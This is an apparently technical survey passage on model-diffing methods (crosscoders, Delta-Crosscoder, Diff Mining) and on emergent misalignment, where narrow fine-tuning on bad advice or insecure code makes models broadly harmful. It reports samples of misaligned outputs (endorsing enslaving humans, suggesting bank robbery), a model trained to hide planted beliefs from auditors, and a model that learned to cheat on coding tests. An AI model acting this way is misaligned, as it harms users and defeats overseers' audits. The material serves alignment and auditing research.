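The vectors dᵢ are the decoder vectors of feature i. Training minimizes

‖h(base) − ĥ(base)‖² + ‖h(tuned) − ĥ(tuned)‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ(base)‖ + ‖dᵢ(tuned)‖)

Unlike a sparse autoencoder's objective, this one has two reconstruction errors, and its sparsity penalty also depends on the lengths of each feature's two decoder vectors. If a feature helps to rebuild only one model's activity, its vector for the other model adds to the penalty without reducing any error, so training shrinks that vector to zero. The lengths should therefore indicate which model uses the feature. A common way to compare them is the score

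½ (1 + (‖d(tuned)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / longer of the two lengths)

It is 1 for a feature found only in the tuned model, 0 for one found only in the base model, and 0.5 if both vectors are equally long.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Anthropic's commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: shared, exclusive to the base model and exclusive to the tuned model. Each exclusive group had between 4,000 and 5,000 features. Some of the base model's exclusive features responded to a kind of conversation that Claude's training discourages. Nearly all shared features had similar directions in both models, but a few thousand had unrelated or even opposed directions. The team suspects that the tuned model uses these concepts in a new way.

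About 99% of the features were shared, which seems to support the view that fine-tuning mostly reuses what the base model already has. But most of the features that weren't shared had no obvious meaning, and the team called its results very preliminary.

Bricken and colleagues, also at Anthropic, proposed a different method in 2024, stage-wise diffing, which tries to separate the effects of a changed model from those of changed text. As Barez and colleagues describe it, researchers train a sparse autoencoder on the base model and then continue its training in three stages:

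1. The base model reads the fine-tuning data.
2. The tuned model reads the original data.
3. The tuned model reads the fine-tuning data.

Features count as likely products of fine-tuning only if they appear in the last stage and no other. This rule is cautious, but narrow fine-tuning often produces real changes that also show up on ordinary text, and the rule could exclude them.

### Shared features that look exclusive

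The decoder lengths turned out to be misleading. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They found two ways the sparsity penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to the chat model.

They call the first "complete shrinkage". Suppose λ is 1, and a feature with an activity of 1 contributes 1 unit to the chat model's activity and 0.4 units to the base model's. In the chat model, a decoder vector of length d costs

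(1 − d)² + d

which is lowest at d = 0.5. In the base model it costs

(0.4 − d)² + d

which is lowest at d = 0. The feature's score is then 1, as if it existed only in the chat model, although its real contributions would give a score of 0.8.

The second is "latent decoupling". If both models contain a concept, the crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature, or with two exclusive features that are active at the same time. If activity is 1 and decoder vectors have length 1, the shared feature adds 1 + 1 = 2 to the training penalty. The two exclusive features add 1 each, so the total is the same and the objective doesn't favour the shared feature. Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of features, one exclusive to each model, with nearly the same direction. About 60% of the pairs were mostly active on different text, so some of them may reflect a real difference in when the models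 use a concept. Other pairs were often active together.

To detect both errors, the team took each feature that looked exclusive to the chat model and found the multiple of it that best fitted each model's activity. They then divided the base model's multiple by the chat model's. A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in both. They calculated the ratio separately for the part of the activity that the crosscoder had reconstructed, where decoupling leaves the feature, and for the part it had missed, where shrinkage leaves it. Most of the 3,176 features that the standard crosscoder had labelled as exclusive to the chat model failed this test.

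The team replaced the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest feature activations in each batch of text, on average 100 per token. This rule doesn't push short decoder vectors to zero. It also discourages splitting a concept into two exclusive features, because they take up two of those places where a shared feature takes up one. Under BatchTopK, the features that looked exclusive to the chat model were clearly separate from the shared ones on both ratios. The team found the same difference between the penalty and BatchTopK in Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights.

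Another distortion comes from the size of the dictionary. *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, reported that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones, according to the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026). Many of the exclusive features also responded to several unrelated things. To find out why, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues built a toy model in which they knew which factors were shared and which were exclusive. The difference in activity appeared with a dictionary of 1,024 features for 700 factors and disappeared with one of 4,096 features for 450 factors.

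This happens because features compete for space in a small dictionary. A shared feature reduces the error in both models, so it improves the objective about twice as much as an equally active exclusive feature. Exclusive features therefore survive mainly if they are active very often. Setting aside some features as shared and giving them a lower penalty reduced the difference. When the penalty used the length of both decoder vectors joined into one, instead of the sum of their separate lengths, no feature came out as exclusive. The number of exclusive features thus depends partly on how researchers train the crosscoder, so the finding that 99% of features in Claude 3 Sonnet are shared is weak evidence about fine-tuning.

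BatchTopK also favours shared features. A feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over one that reduces it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When Minder and colleagues chose the strongest features separately for each model, more features looked exclusive to one model, but there was also more decoupling, and the number that passed their test did not increase.

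### Features specific to the chat model

Minder and colleagues then tested whether the remaining features affect the model's behaviour. They took the base model's activity at the middle layer, added the chat model's version of selected features, and ran the result through the chat model's later layers. They measured how much the resulting next-token predictions differed from the chat model's.

Adding all the features removed 59% of the difference over full responses and 78% over roughly the first nine tokens, where the two models differ most. These figures were almost the same for both crosscoders, so the penalty had affected the labels more than the information the crosscoder captured. The labels mattered when the team added only some of the features. The team split the 3,176 highest-scoring BatchTopK features into halves by score. On the early tokens, the higher-scoring half removed 50%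 of the difference and the lower-scoring half removed 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the higher-scoring half removed slightly less than the lower-scoring half.

Many of the surviving features had clear meanings. One was active when the user stated something false, and another when the user asked about the model's own experiences or feelings. Of the several features related to refusal, one was active on "How to build a bomb?" but not on a remark about disliking French people, and another showed the opposite pattern. So this model has several triggers for refusal, which a single refusal steering vector would not separate.

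About 40% of the exclusive features were active mainly on the special tokens that mark where the user's message ends and the model's answer begins. The team therefore tried a much simpler intervention, copying the chat model's full activity at these tokens and keeping the base model's everywhere else. This worked as well as, or slightly better than, adding the more specific half of the features. The result suggests that much of the chat behaviour depends on a few positions, but unlike the features, it doesn't show what information those positions contain.

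The crosscoder also failed to reconstruct much of the chat model's activity. Over full responses, the part it missed was slightly more useful for reproducing the chat model's output than the part it captured. Its results also can't show whether a feature is new or whether fine-tuning only changed when an old one is active. Barez and colleagues add that fine-tuning can rotate a feature's direction, which may also make an old feature look new. They recommend treating exclusive features as hypotheses.

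### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Chat training changes many things at once, so nobody has a complete list of the differences a method should find. Researchers therefore also test these methods on models tuned for one narrow purpose, such as treating false claims about baking cakes as true. Minder, Dumas and two other researchers developed a simple comparison, the Activation Difference Lens, that can reveal the training topic of such models. Kocher and colleagues, who include Minder and Dumas, explain that it averages the difference between the two models' activity over ordinary text unrelated to the fine-tuning. It then converts this average into tokens with a method such as the logit lens, and also adds it to the tuned model's activity as a steering vector. For a model tuned on cake baking, words about cakes can become more likely even in unrelated text.

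The researchers scored the method in two ways. First, a language model given a description of the fine-tuning topic judged what share of the tokens were relevant to it. Second, an AI agent that didn't know the topic examined the results, questioned both models and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about. Another language model graded this guess from 1 to 5. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) explains that a grade of 2 already means the guess identifies the general topic, while higher grades require more specific knowledge of the training objective.

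These traces may be so clear because the test models are unrealistic. A model fine-tuned only on documents about cakes isn't penalized for predicting words about cakes in unrelated contexts. Minder et al. argue that such models are too easy to detect to be a realistic test for auditors. The Activation Difference Lens performs worse when the fine-tuning data also contains unrelated text. That would be expected if the traces come from overfitting to a narrow dataset, since training on ordinary text penalizes misplaced words about cakes. The result isn't conclusive, because mixing in other text also makes the cake documents a smaller share of the training data.

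### Delta-Crosscoder

An ordinary crosscoder often misses narrow fine-tuning, even though a simple average can detect it. The change in activity is usually small, so representing it does little to reduce the reconstruction error, and common shared features take the available places. Kassem and colleagues designed Delta-Crosscoder, published in March 2026, to correct this. It adds a term to the objective for the difference between the models:

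‖(h(tuned) − h(base)) − Σ fᵢ (dᵢ(tuned) − dᵢ(base))‖²

The sum leaves out the 20% of features reserved as shared, so they can't absorb the difference. Each group also has its own limit on how many features can be active.

The researchers also chose text that should show how the two models differ. They had the base model answer half of 200,000 general prompts and the tuned model answer the other half, then ran both models on all the resulting text. The tuned model's answers are more likely to involve whatever fine-tuning changed, even when the prompts don't. This text made up about a tenth of the roughly 200 million training tokens.

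They tested the method on ten tuned models with up to 9 billion weights. Two had learned false claims, about cake baking and about a vote on abortion in Kansas. One had learned to give hints about the word "gold" without saying it, and another had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. The other six showed emergent misalignment, broad bad behaviour after training on narrow bad advice. For each model, the team examined the three non-shared features whose decoder vectors differed most in length in favour of the tuned model. A method succeeded if it found a feature that steering and the most strongly activating texts both linked to the fine-tuning:

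| Method | Successes out of ten models |
|---|---|
| Delta-Crosscoder | 10 |
| Crosscoder with some features reserved as shared | 6 |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 200 active features | 4 or 5 (the paper gives both) |
| BatchTopK crosscoder, 400 active features | 4 |

The feature for cake baking gave one of the clearest results. Adding it made the tuned model mention oven temperatures when answering unrelated questions. It also made the base model agree that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F, a claim it otherwise denied. As with the steering vectors for reasoning, this doesn't show that the behavior was already present in the base model.

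The standard for success was fairly generous, as the cat preference case shows. Steering with the feature had weak and inconsistent effects on unrelated prompts, and in the base model it increased talk of animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. However, the texts that activated the feature most contained cat words and number patterns like those in the training data.

The study reports a false-positive rate of 0% for Delta-Crosscoder, but the cases it counts as false positives are misses, in which a method finds no working feature for a model. It tested for actual false positives by comparing two identical copies of Llama-3.1-8B. All the non-shared features had nearly equal decoder lengths in the two copies, as they should. But this is an easy test, because identical models have no differences for the crosscoder to misrepresent. Comparing a model with a version tuned on harmless,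 varied text would be more informative.

Kassem and colleagues also compared Delta-Crosscoder with an older method, the Activation Difference Lens. They showed a language model five texts that strongly activated a feature and two steered answers, and asked it to guess the purpose of the fine-tuning. On false claims and emergent misalignment, Delta-Crosscoder's grades were similar to the older method's best published grades. Both methods got perfect grades on the hidden word, and the older method did better on the cat preference. The older method's agent could question the models and Delta-Crosscoder's grader could not, which makes Delta-Crosscoder's results more impressive. However, Delta-Crosscoder's training text included the fine-tuning data by default, though Kassem and colleagues report that leaving it out made no qualitative difference.

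### Diff Mining

Kocher and colleagues' method, from August 2026, doesn't use internal activity at all. Diff Mining runs both models on ordinary web text and subtracts their logits for every possible next token v after each context x:

Δ(v, x) = logit(tuned, v, x) − logit(base, v, x)

At each position, the method lists the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then counts how often each token appears across the lists. The recommended setting uses the first 30 positions of 1,000 texts, which gives 30,000 lists. Logits contain more information than the model's written answers, because a token can become much more likely and still be too unlikely to appear in the text.

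The main comparison of Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens used versions of Qwen3-1.7B tuned on the false claims about cakes. The training data ranged from cake documents alone to a mixture with twice as much ordinary text as cake text. At every ratio, Diff Mining found a larger share of relevant tokens than the Lens, and the agent made better guesses with its results. The traces therefore remain when the training data is more diluted, but this comparison covers only one small model and one topic.

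The team also applied Diff Mining to a copy of the model from the auditing exercise, based on Llama-3.3-70B. Further training had taught this model to hide its 52 false beliefs. The table gives some of the tokens that Diff Mining found, with the share of lists on which each appeared:

| Token | Share of lists | Planted belief about reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Kotlin | 14.9% | They penalize a certain type of variable in Kotlin, a programming language |
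| chocolate | 12.5% | They prefer recipes that contain chocolate |
| atomic | 11.5% | They like to see an element's atomic number after its name |
| decimal | 10.8% | They prefer numbers with at least one decimal place |
| population | 7.7% | They like to see a country's population after its name |

A typical vocabulary has at least 100,000 tokens, so if every token were equally likely to be on a list, each would appear on about 0.1% of lists or fewer. But common words such as "for" and "to" also reached 7–8%, so "population" could be noise. "Kotlin" and "chocolate" are harder to dismiss as noise.

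Kocher and colleagues found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 beliefs, which is impressive for a method that needs no guesses about what to look for. However, they matched the tokens to a list of beliefs they already had. An auditor without that list who saw "chocolate" would still have to work out that the model connects it with recipes and reward models. With 52 beliefs on the list, a general word such as "math" can also match one by chance.

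The choice of text affects what the method finds. Multilingual text produced colour words, which match a belief that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a colour. School mathematics problems produced "odds", which matches a belief about how to write probabilities. A variant that groups tokens by how often they rise together mostly separated two topics, cakes and programming, in a model tuned on both. It also found a group of fragments in capital letters, which came from headings in the training documents.

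### Whether comparing outputs is enough

Comparing outputs seems to reveal what a model was tuned on at least as well as analysing internal activity does. Diff Mining, which compares outputs, beat the Activation Difference Lens on the diluted cake models, while Delta-Crosscoder roughly matched the lens on most of the models in its own tests. This evidence is indirect, because Diff Mining and Delta-Crosscoder have not been compared on the same models.

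Comparing only the models' written answers can be enough for some purposes. Barez and colleagues report on a 2026 study by Kempf and colleagues in which a language model compared many pairs of answers from two models and summarized the differences. This approach matched a method based on sparse autoencoders on many measures, and found more abstract differences in behaviour. It also works when a company gives users access only to a model's answers. Diff Mining, by contrast, needs the logits of both models, and both must divide text into the same tokens.

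Internal features are more useful for explaining and changing the behaviour. A list of tokens can reveal that a model was tuned on cakes, but researchers can add or remove a feature to test what causes the false claim. The separate refusal features in Gemma also describe a distinction that a list of more likely words might not reveal. It therefore makes sense to start with the outputs, as Kocher and colleagues recommend, and then use internal methods to investigate what those outputs show.

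Both approaches still depend on the choice of text. A crosscoder can learn a feature only if the feature is active somewhere in its training text, and Diff Mining found the colour words only with multilingual text. If a behaviour depends on a rare trigger that has no effect on other text, both can miss it unless the chosen text includes the trigger.

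## Narrow fine-tuning that changes behaviour broadly

Kassem and colleagues tested Delta-Crosscoder on ten models. Six of these had been trained on bad advice about one subject and then behaved badly on many others. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in early 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a hidden security flaw. The tuned model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers advocated enslaving humans or expressed sympathy for Nazism.

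*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports two controls in which the effect did not appear: fine-tuning on secure code, and fine-tuning on insecure code that the data presented as educational. Learning to write insecure code is therefore not enough to cause the effect, and it seems to matter that the assistant gives a flawed answer to someone who expects a good one.

### How often the answers are harmful

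Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured the effect in four open models. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful advice about medicine, law or computer security, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. GPT-4o-mini graded every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. The table gives the share of misaligned answers:

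| Model | Medical advice | Legal advice | Security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 22.9% | 23.8% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.7% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.5% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.0% | 25.4% | 27.1% |

Versions of the same models trained on good advice in the same fields gave misaligned answers at most 0.42% of the time, or one answer in 240.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) produced the effect in GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on bad advice in eight fields (*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtle errors in the training data caused slightly more misalignment than obvious ones. A version of GPT-4o without safety training became about as misaligned as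 the ordinary one, so the effect isn't just a loss of learned refusals.

### A direction shared by different models

Turner and colleagues looked for the smallest change that produces the effect. According to Wang and colleagues, Turner's group found the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights, and could produce it with a rank-one LoRA adapter on a single weight matrix. A model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent.

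A rank-one adapter changes the output of its matrix for an input x by

B(Ax)

where B is one fixed vector and Ax is a single number. The adapter therefore always pushes the model's activity along the same line, and only the size and sign of the push depend on the input. To make the model give bad medical advice and nothing else, training would have to find an A for which Ax is large on medical questions and close to zero on all others.

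Soligo and colleagues looked for such a line in a similar model by subtracting its average activity on aligned answers from its average activity on misaligned ones. Adding the resulting steering vector, v, to the original model's activity made that model misaligned. Removing the component along v from the activity of models tuned on other data made them more aligned. When the team calculated v separately for models tuned on different datasets, most of the cosine similarities between the vectors were above 0.8.

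Comparisons of model weights also suggest that different narrow tasks lead to a shared solution. *Shared Parameter Subspaces and Cross-Task Linearity in Emergently Misaligned Behavior* reports that the weight changes from different tasks have high cosine similarities, and that models whose weights lie between those of two misaligned models are consistently harmful too.

### Persona features

Finding a direction that separates good answers from bad ones doesn't explain what the model represents along it. To find out, Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using pretraining text. They ran GPT-4o on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, and picked the 1,000 features whose average activity had increased most. They then steered the original model with each of these features and kept the ten that caused the most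 misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

The strongest of the ten features, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona" feature, activates on toxic speech by morally questionable characters and on jailbreak prompts that ask the model to play a character. Steering with this feature made GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering the misaligned models in the opposite direction suppressed their misalignment. The increase in the feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Six of the other features relate to sarcasm or satire.

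The feature is more sensitive than the behavioural test. Models trained on a mix of good and bad answers became misaligned only once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad, but the feature's activity had already increased substantially at 5%. It also rose in a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat on coding tests. That model scored 0% for misalignment but was more deceptive than its control. An increase is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't show that a model will give openly malicious answers.

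The sparse autoencoder learned its features from pretraining text, so it would have missed any new feature that fine-tuning created. Reinforcement learning gives more independent evidence that the persona existed before fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues rewarded the reasoning model o3-mini for wrong answers, and it became broadly misaligned too. The training signal was a single score for each answer, so the details of the bad behaviour must have come largely from the model. The model sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning.

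Vetter and colleagues repeated the feature analysis in their four open models. In Gemma 3, they found a feature that responds to attempts to put a model into an "evil" mode. When they steered the well-behaved version with this feature, 62% of its answers were misaligned, whereas fine-tuning on bad advice had produced at most 35%. In Gemma 2, steering against another feature reduced the misaligned versions' rate of misaligned answers to about 1%.

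Choosing features by their apparent meaning helped, although only about 20% of the chosen features induced misalignment. In the three models with a random control, the chosen features produced 2.2–4.6% misaligned answers on average at their best steering strength, compared with 0.06–0.2% for random features that had also shifted during fine-tuning. The features that increased most were no better for steering than those that increased less. In Qwen and Gemma 2, the feature that induced the most misalignment failed to remove it across the three fields. That feature is enough to cause misalignment, but fine-tuning probably didn't work mainly through it.

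### Reversing the effect

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model they had tuned on insecure code and trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, misalignment had fallen to 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. Good advice in another field thus suppressed the broad misalignment, but even after longer training, the model trained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one trained on secure code.

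Some rapid reversals may have a more superficial cause. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. The model seemed to become aligned within 40 examples and stay aligned during the third phase. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and the third phase made the model misaligned again. This doesn't overturn the result for GPT-4o, but that result would be more convincing with the same control.

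### Limits of the shared direction

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that the shared direction is partly a product of similar training data. Most of the datasets in earlier comparisons consisted of advice. Li and colleagues calculated the direction for a wider range of datasets, some of which they had rewritten as code without changing the content. For instance, a piece of bad medical advice became a function that returned it. The table gives the average cosine similarity across layers:

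| Model | Datasets compared | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic tastes | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic tastes as code | −0.12 |

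Datasets in similar formats lead to similar directions even when their subjects have little in common, while the same medical advice in two formats leads to only moderately similar directions. Averaged across models and datasets, the code format produced about half as much misalignment as the advice format.

The researchers then removed directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing its own direction lowered the rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the direction found in the insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. The increase is hard to explain, since removing a nearly unrelated direction should have little effect. It was also measured in only one model, at one layer. Still, it shows that removing a direction found in one misaligned model does not always reduce misalignment in another.

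The low similarity is compatible with a shared cause. Models tuned on insecure code sometimes answer ordinary questions with code, which graders don't count as misaligned. If the aligned answers contain more code than the misaligned ones, the difference between the two averages partly separates prose from code. Two models could then share a persona feature and still have very different directions. The toxic persona feature increased both in the GPT-4o models tuned on bad advice and in those tuned on insecure code, which fits this explanation.

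### Harm decreases with distance from the training data

If fine-tuning simply switched a model to an evil persona, the subject of a question should make little difference. Li and colleagues tested this with 822 prompts from real chat conversations, all of which a model could plausibly answer in a harmful way. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each prompt was from the training data in the original model's activity:

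distance = 1 − cos(h(prompt), average h(training prompts))

After fine-tuning, prompts closer to the training data led to more harmful answers in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the graded harmfulness of the answer averaged −0.73. There was almost no correlation before fine-tuning (−0.07).

This is good evidence that the harm spreads unevenly. However, distance predicts the answer to a single prompt less well than the correlation of −0.73 suggests, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts into groups of up to 20 and correlated the group averages. They also reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each model, though many other layers gave similar results. For the three advice datasets, but not the insecure-code dataset, the closest prompts also tended to be the most open-ended, and open-ended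 prompts leave more room for a harmful answer.

They also compared four models tuned on insecure code with the original models instructed to be evil. On a broader set of prompts, the average correlation was −0.75 for the tuned models and −0.08 for the instructed ones. The second average combines very different values, including 0.69 for Gemma and −0.66 for Olmo. Olmo's correlation after fine-tuning was −0.65, almost the same as under the instruction. The comparison counts against a uniform switch, but it is compatible with a persona feature that becomes more active on prompts similar to the training data.

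### Why the general solution wins

A model can fit a dataset of bad medical advice by giving bad advice only about medicine or by giving bad advice about everything. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk about the original discovery, Evans (2025) suggests that the broad behaviour appears because nothing in the training data discourages it outside the narrow field. This explains why training can produce the broad behaviour, but not why it is more likely to produce that than the narrow behaviour.

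Soligo and colleagues addressed that question in a second study and found that the general solution consistently reaches a lower loss on the narrow training set, according to *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*. Wang and colleagues offer a mechanism for this. Pretraining gives the model a representation of characters who give bad advice, and strengthening that representation makes every bad answer in the training set more likely at once. A narrow solution must also restrict the change to one subject. In a rank-one adapter, that means finding an A that responds to the subject as well as a B that points towards the persona. This explanation resembles the circuit efficiency theory of grokking, in which training favours the solution that achieves more with smaller weights.

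The distance results suggest that the tuned models learned something between the two solutions, a general tendency that weakens on less similar prompts. This partial restriction could come from how the original model represents prompts, even if nothing in training pushed the behaviour to stay narrow.

Minegishi and colleagues proposed in 2026 that the spread is a side effect of superposition, the overlap between features. Suppose two features have directions d₁ and d₂ of length 1. If fine-tuning increases the activity along d₁ by δ, the activity along d₂ changes by

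δ(d₁ · d₂)

If two features have an overlap of 0.2, strengthening one by 5 also strengthens the other by 1. Training on insecure code could therefore strengthen toxic features that lie close to the features of insecure code, even if strengthening them did not lower the loss.

This account predicts that datasets that cause misalignment have features closer to toxic ones than harmless datasets do. Shi and colleagues report measurements that agree with this prediction in Llama-3.1-8B, gpt-oss-20B and three sizes of Gemma-2. Minegishi and colleagues removed the half of a mixed set of secure and insecure code that was closest to toxic features. The number of misaligned answers from Gemma-2-2B fell from 87 to 57, a larger drop than when the same number of examples was removed at random. Filtering with a language model that judged the examples directly worked equally well. The geometric filter may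 therefore have worked largely by removing the insecure code, which would help under any explanation.

Vetter and colleagues showed that closeness to toxic features is not enough for training data to cause misalignment reliably. They searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the features that had caused misalignment in their steering tests, and found stories about villains, domination and harmful uses of power. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause misalignment, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content did. Together with the effect of rewriting advice as code, this suggests that the model has to learn the bad behaviour in the assistant's role, in a form similar to the conversations in which researchers test it. This result fits the persona account better than an account based only on overlapping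 features.

### The abrupt turn and grokking

Betley and colleagues drew an analogy between emergent misalignment and grokking, and Turner and colleagues found a sudden change that seemed to support it. During the training of a rank-one adapter, the path of its learned vector turned abruptly, and this coincided with a sharp transition from aligned to misaligned behaviour. To measure such turns, Rao and colleagues compare the vector v at step t with its values five steps earlier and later:

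cos(vₜ₊₅ − vₜ, vₜ₋₅ − vₜ)

If the vector keeps moving in a straight line, the two differences point in opposite directions and the result is −1. A right-angled turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives 1.

Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with a rank-one adapter on Qwen2.5-14B. They found a spike in this measure at about step 200 of the first phase, but misaligned answers became common at a different time, soon after training on risky advice began. In the later phases the measure rose and fell repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. One weakness of this comparison is that the behavioural results they cite come from a rank-32 adapter, not the rank-one adapter. Still, the measure doesn't seem to be a reliable sign of when a model becomes misaligned.

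Even a turn that coincided exactly with the change in behaviour would not make this grokking, because in grokking a network first fits its training data and generalizes only much later. There is little sign of that pattern here. Vetter and colleagues trained on each of 5,400 examples only once, over about 340 steps, so the models had little opportunity to memorize the set before misalignment appeared. When Wang and colleagues trained o3-mini by reinforcement learning, misalignment increased as training went on, with no long plateau after the model had learned the task. A closer parallel is the small transformer that learned five-digit addition from new examples at every step. Its loss dropped abruptly, but its test performance did not lag behind its training performance.

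Some of the suddenness may also come from the scoring, as with test accuracy in grokking. If further training gradually lowers the alignment scores of all a model's answers from about 45 to 25, the share counted as misaligned rises quickly as the scores fall below the cutoff of 30.

Different kinds of bad behaviour can still appear at different times. A 2026 workshop study, also titled *Emergent Misalignment*, tested Qwen2.5-7B at every checkpoint while it trained on medical data. Hallucinations, in which the model states false information as fact, increased early in training, before the other misaligned behaviour. This could mean that the model first learns to give wrong answers and only later adopts a broader persona, but the order in which the behaviours appeared doesn't show that the second mechanism replaced the first.

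A stricter test would be to remove the misalignment direction at every checkpoint and measure the loss on the narrow training examples, following the method used on the modulo-113 network. If the model first memorized the bad advice and later replaced it with a general solution, removing the direction would raise the loss only slightly early in training and much more later. If the model relied on the general solution from the start, removing the direction would raise the loss substantially as soon as the training loss began to fall.
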